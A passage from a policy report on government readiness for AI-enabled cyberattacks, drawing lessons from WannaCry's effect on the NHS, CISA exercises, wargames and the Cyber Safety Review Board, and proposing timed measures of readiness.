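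Wasil and colleagues reasoned from hypothetical scenarios, without observing how officials handle a real warning. The events of June 2026 fit their account only partly. Amazon's report about Fable 5 reached senior officials within a day, and the problems arose in the response, though a large company can reach the White House more easily than a worried engineer can. Wasil and colleagues' cyber scenario also concerns a foreign state that steals a powerful model's weights. Because stolen weights cannot be recovered, most of the advice for that scenario is about preventing theft, and it offers little help with thousands of attacks using tools that anyone can download. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also concentrates on a single danger, loss of control.

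The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, emphasised legal powers more in its September 2025 report on AI security incidents. According to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the Centre warned that British ministers lacked the legal powers they would need to intervene in a crisis. The Centre wanted ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to a model, and it wanted leading AI companies to take part in regular tests of the country's readiness.

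The warning is too strong if it covers the gravest emergencies, because the Civil Contingencies Act already lets ministers make almost any regulation. It is more convincing for an emergency that involves one company and needs one narrow order. The government seems to have accepted at least part of the argument. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that in September 2026 ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

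The pilot gives some support to both sets of advice. Clear responsibilities and ready contacts, which Wasil and colleagues recommended, help in many scenarios. The Centre's power to restrict a model would matter in fewer scenarios, but could decide the outcome in those. A government should begin with contacts and responsibilities because they are inexpensive and need no new law.

### What an untested plan cost the NHS

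On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware began locking computers in England's National Health Service (NHS). The Department of Health had a plan that set out who should do what in a cyberattack, but had never tested it with local organisations. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) describes the result.

Hospitals reported the attack to several bodies, including local police. NHS England, the national body that took charge, declared a major incident at 4 p.m. and set up a single point of coordination at 6:45 p.m. Many local organisations could no longer use email, because WannaCry had infected them or they had shut it down as a precaution. Staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. NHS England's IT team had nobody on call, so people came in voluntarily.

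WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and some other services. It locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 reported disruption but not infection. Some of these had turned off email and other systems on their own initiative because central advice came too late, and staff had to use pen and paper. NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

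A rehearsal would not have prevented most of this. Every infected organisation was running a version of Windows that was unpatched or no longer supported, despite alerts in March and April, and some of the precautionary shutdowns may have been wise. But a rehearsal could have saved several hours on the first day, and perhaps avoided some of the shutdowns, by showing hospitals whom to contact and how to do it without email. No plan had provided for the "kill switch" that a security researcher activated that evening, which stopped WannaCry from locking more devices. Without it, the damage could have been much worse.

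### From the meeting room to a live network

The cheapest way to test a plan is a tabletop exercise, in which an organiser describes an attack in stages and officials say what they would do and whom they would contact. An hour-long exercise might have shown the NHS that its hospitals would report to different places. Checking whether anyone answers the phone at night requires a live exercise.

The largest American example is CISA's Cyber Storm. CISA's *Prepared Together Cyber Storm IX Recap* counts over 2,200 participants in the 2024 exercise, from 300 organisations including 35 federal bodies, 11 states and nine partner countries. They spent three days responding to a simulated campaign against critical infrastructure. According to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024), the attackers exploited badly configured cloud services, and food and agriculture was the main sector affected.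 An exercise of this size tests coordination well, the ability that ranked highest in the pilot. But Cyber Storm IX simulated one coordinated campaign, which is easier to recognise as an emergency than hundreds of unrelated break-ins.

CISA has also run two tabletop exercises on AI. Their objectives, listed in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, concern incidents in systems that use AI, such as a company's own chatbot. The exercises helped CISA write its January 2025 guide to sharing information about such incidents. The guide would be of limited use to a water utility if an AI agent attacked it using an ordinary stolen password.

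Military planners have addressed the problem more directly. On 27 April 2026 the US Army brought technology companies to the Pentagon for an exercise on using AI in cyber defence, set in a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific (U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*). The Army plans to use what it learned to test new capabilities within 30 to 90 days, according to ExecutiveGov. That is a good deadline for any exercise, because findings are of little use if they are reported a year later.

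CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a wargame set during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing, the attacker, against a bipartisan group playing Washington. Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten areas of attack, including ports, airports and freight rail. Players therefore had to choose what to leave undefended, as an overloaded response team must.

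Both scenarios involve a military crisis in the same part of the world. They can prepare officials for sabotage by a state, but not for a morning when 200 clinics and councils ask for help. If most AI exercises follow this pattern, they will repeat the bias of the 15 American planning scenarios. An exercise for a flood of attacks could use real call handlers and give them more requests than they can meet. Some callers should have ordinary outages rather than attacks, and the usual contact at the AI developer should be away.

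Hands-on exercises test skills that discussion cannot. According to the National Guard, teams in Cyber Shield 2026 had to find intruders and protect networks during a simulated attack on electrical power. CISA goes further by attacking the real networks of organisations that agree to it. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes two such tests. One organisation's security team stopped the first intrusion within minutes, while the other received alerts but largely let the attack continue. CISA then resumed the test at the stronger organisation as if an intruder had already got in, and eventually took control of the main network at both. Two cases can't show how common such weaknesses are, but they do show that an organisation can receive alerts and still fail to respond effectively.

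### Who investigates afterwards?

Real incidents do more damage than any other test of a plan, so governments should learn as much as they can from them. The United States set up the Cyber Safety Review Board for this purpose in 2022, on an order President Joe Biden issued after the SolarWinds breach. The board looked for causes without punishing anyone, much as air accident investigators do.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's April 2024 report shows why independence matters. In 2023, Chinese hackers read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate. A federal agency that relies on Microsoft's software, and on its help in emergencies, might have hesitated to publish those findings.

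The board also had serious weaknesses. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some members worked for competitors of the companies it examined. Biden's order required it to review the SolarWinds breach first, but it never did. These weaknesses justified giving it stronger powers and clearer rules on conflicts of interest. Instead, the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Congress, the GAO and agencies' inspectors general can still investigate, but they mostly examine the government. The board could examine a company and several agencies in a single review, as investigating an attack involving an AI developer would require.

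The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* proposes a permanent independent body, created by law, to advise on preparedness for every kind of national emergency. It also recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published results. That interval is too long for cyberattacks. Even at the slower of AISI's two estimates, a doubling every eight months, the length of hacking tasks AI can complete would grow more than twentyfold between exercises. Yearly exercises would be more suitable, and plans should have an expiry date, as former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance suggested to the inquiry.

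Reviews help only if someone acts on them. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a government agency help change an AI developer's security and safety procedures after an incident. That would make it harder for a company to accept a finding and then ignore it.

### Measures of readiness

In 2019 an international index ranked Britain second in the world for health security. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry points out that such assurances left open the question "prepared for what?" Counting plans written or exercises held leaves the same question open. Timing specific tasks is more useful. Members of the House Homeland Security Committee could ask for these times at *Not If, But When*, a hearing on America's readiness for a major incident due on 10 December 2026.

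| Measure | How to test it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to reach every operator of an affected product | Send a test warning and count confirmed replies | On the day of the PHP patch, some operators were still finding out whether they ran PHP |
| Hours until victims know who is in charge | Start an exercise without notice | NHS England took most of a day in 2017 |
| Minutes to contain an intruder | Attack the network with the owner's consent | Some AI-assisted break-ins take less than three hours |
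| Minutes for an AI developer to search its records | Call its contact at night with invented internet addresses | In the eight-hospital example, saving an hour protected four more hospitals |
| Share of agencies that meet a deadline | Inspect their systems on the day | 88 of 102 agencies missed a 2025 deadline on cloud security |
| Hours to restore essential records | Rebuild them on spare machines from an offline backup | Ireland's health service needed about four months to restore all its servers |

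For the first measure, the slowest replies matter more than the average. Suppose 5,000 operators use a vulnerable pump controller and CISA has contact details for 4,000 of them. It emails a warning, and 3,200 confirm within six hours. Twenty staff making six calls an hour each would then need almost seven more hours to phone the other 800. CISA still wouldn't have reached the 1,000 operators it can't identify. Finding them could take at least 50 subpoenas, while attackers can find the same controllers by scanning the internet. An official could truthfully report that most operators confirmed the warning within six hours, but the 1,000 unidentified operators show where to spend money before the next emergency.

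Any of these figures can mislead if people prepare for the test. An operator who knows a test message will come on Tuesday will have someone watching for it, so the tests should come without notice, some of them at weekends. The government can publish national totals and keep the names of weak operators private, which lets voters and legislators follow progress without giving attackers a list of targets.
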